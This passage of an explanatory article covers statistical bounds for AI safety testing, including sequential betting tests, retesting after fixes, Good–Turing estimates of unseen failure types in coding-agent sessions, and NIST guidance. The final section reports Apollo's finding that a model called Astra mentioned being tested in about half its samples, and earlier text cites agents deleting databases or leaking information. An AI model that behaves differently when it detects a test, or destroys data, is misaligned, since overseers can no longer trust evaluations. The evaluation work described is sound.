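where *X* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the true rate is *u* or higher, the gambler gains nothing on average. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Testers can therefore stop whenever the money reaches 20 dollars and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below *u*.

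With *u* at 1% and *λ* at 1, a clean run reaches 20 dollars after 302 trials, three more than the usual 299. But a single failure would wipe out 99% of the money. Dividing the dollar evenly among all bet sizes from 0 to 1 reduces that loss but raises the number of clean trials required to 454. A test that allows repeated checking and can survive a failure therefore needs about 50% more trials than the usual 299.

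### Testing again after a fix

Developers usually respond to a failure by changing the model or its safeguards, which may change the failure rate. Suppose a developer finds two failures in 1,000 runs, makes a fix, and sees no failures in another 300 runs. The upper bound on the failure rate depends on which runs the developer counts.

| Runs counted | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| New runs only, 0 of 300 | 0.99% |
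| All runs except the two failures, 0 of 1,298 | 0.23% |
| All runs, 2 of 1,300 | 0.48% |

The first bound is valid without any assumption about the fix. The second is wrong because it counts the old model's successes but leaves out its failures. The third is valid if the fix did not raise the overall event rate, since the old runs then come from a model at least as likely to fail as the new one. This assumption is often plausible, but a change that stops one kind of failure can cause another. A developer who pools the runs should therefore state the assumption and give both sets of counts.

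A clean retest is also weaker evidence that a fix worked if it follows many earlier fixes and retests. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 1% through ten ineffective fixes, each followed by a new 300-run test. The chance that at least one of the ten tests shows no failures is about 40%. A report that includes only the last round can make a chance result look like a successful fix.

Retesting the cases that failed shows only whether a fix works on those cases. After human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information, OpenAI changed the rules about when dots must ask for approval and retested selected scenarios. The changes solved the problems in those scenarios, but the retest doesn't give a failure rate for new ones. To estimate that rate, the developer needs test cases that weren't used to design the fix.

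### Failures nobody thought to count

A count of zero covers only the events testers were looking for. An agent that never leaks a password may still delete a database. When testers examine whole sessions for any kind of failure, they can estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure.

The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which ecologists use to estimate how many animals belong to undiscovered species. If *n* sessions contain *f*₁ types of failure that appeared exactly once, the estimated probability that the next session reveals a new type is

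*f*₁ / *n*

We can see why by removing one session from the data and checking whether its failure is new compared with the rest, which is true only if its type appeared nowhere else. Repeating this for all *n* sessions gives *f*₁ new types. If 1,000 sessions contain 12 types of failure and seven of them appeared only once, the estimate is 7/1,000, or 0.7%.

When testers see no failures, the estimate is zero, which is misleading on its own, so they need an upper bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, from November 2026, gives one that remains valid even if they check it after every session. It further adjusts the betting game by dividing the money among gamblers who start at different times, because early sessions reveal many new types and would ruin a gambler who started at once.

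The researchers tested the bound on 4,961 real sessions with coding agents. An AI judge described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 types. The researchers then simulated 1,000 tests by drawing from these sessions at random, with repeats allowed. The true probability of a new type began at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. In 97.3% of the tests, the bound stayed above the true value throughout the first 3,000 sessions. It was tighter than two bounds based on the Good–Turing estimate, one of which isn't valid under repeated checking.

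Stopping when the bound fell below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, with a correct label for each. Labelling is expensive, so the researchers also tried a cheaper AI labeller combined with random checks against the correct labels. This needed 896 correct labels but 8,943 sessions. Another version, which checked labels when the labeller was uncertain, needed 6,291 sessions and 3,297 correct labels, more of both than labelling every session correctly.

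These results depend heavily on how finely the software divided the failures. Each type had fewer than two failing sessions on average, so most new failures counted as new types. With broader types, the probability of seeing a new one would fall faster, even if the agent did not change. The researchers suggest treating a failure as new if existing safeguards would not prevent it. That definition is more useful to a developer but harder to apply consistently.

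The bound also treats all failures as equally serious. A 1% chance of a new type of formatting error is much less serious than a 1% chance of a new way to destroy data. As the study acknowledges, no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

### What NIST's guidance covers

The US standards institute NIST has addressed some of these problems in two documents. In January 2026 it released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through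 CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST centre responsible for the draft has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's advice to evaluators, which is to quantify uncertainty, share details of the test, consider publishing results for individual items, and qualify their claims. The draft also lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want NIST to also recommend repeated runs and reports of failure severity, since an average can hide a rare disaster. Repeated runs would help detect unreliable agents but would do little to detect rare failures. The researchers ran each task five times, and a 1-in-1,000 failure would appear in five runs only 0.5% of the time.

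The second document, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), is final. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The distinction applies to zero results. If dots repeated the same 151 tasks without failing, that would be good evidence about those tasks, but the 1.96% bound concerns the wider group of tasks they represent. NIST's summary, *New Report*, recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions.

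Keller and colleagues recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. They tested these models on 22 AI systems and three ordinary capability benchmarks, where wrong answers are common. If a system has no failures, such a model gives no finite estimate of its ability unless the analyst adds an assumption about how high the ability could be. METR's curve has the same problem when an agent passes every task.

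Neither NIST's announcement of AI 800-2 nor Princeton's account of the draft includes a rule for zero counts. The draft covers automated benchmarks, not adaptive attacks by human experts, though NIST expects to publish guidance on other kinds of test. In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI evaluators, published its own guidance, which excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. Official guidance is therefore most limited for rare, severe failures, where a zero is easiest to misread.

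### The case against heavier reporting

One objection to detailed reporting is the work it takes. Kaur proposes a form with 22 entries for each kind of harm and each model, and argues that developers already have everything they need to complete it. They do have the counts, and can calculate the bounds from them in seconds, but they are less likely to have what some other entries require, such as a positive control or a large collection of real attackers' prompts. Requiring the full form for every result could lead developers to publish fewer results. The seven items above are a more realistic minimum, because competent testers already record most of them.

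Developers may also worry that publishing details will help attackers. OpenAI withholds parts of its internal safeguards report for this reason. That is a fair reason to withhold descriptions of successful attacks, but publishing that a test had 100 sessions and three invalid ones would barely help an attacker.

Publishing an upper bound can also make a developer look worse. A reader may take "up to 2.95%" as a forecast and prefer a competitor that ran a smaller test and published "0.0%". This is a good argument for a common standard. If both developers reported counts and upper bounds, the larger test would have the smaller upper bound.

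False precision is a more serious concern. A figure such as 0.018% looks scientific even if it wrongly counts emails as separate trials, and a bound accounts only for chance. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. That test had 20,000 clean runs and a bound of 0.015%, so chance was its smallest problem, and another 20,000 runs would have added very little. Readers can see this only because the report gives both the number of runs and the rate of test awareness. A 0.0% reported alone has the same weaknesses as a bound, but readers have no way to find them.
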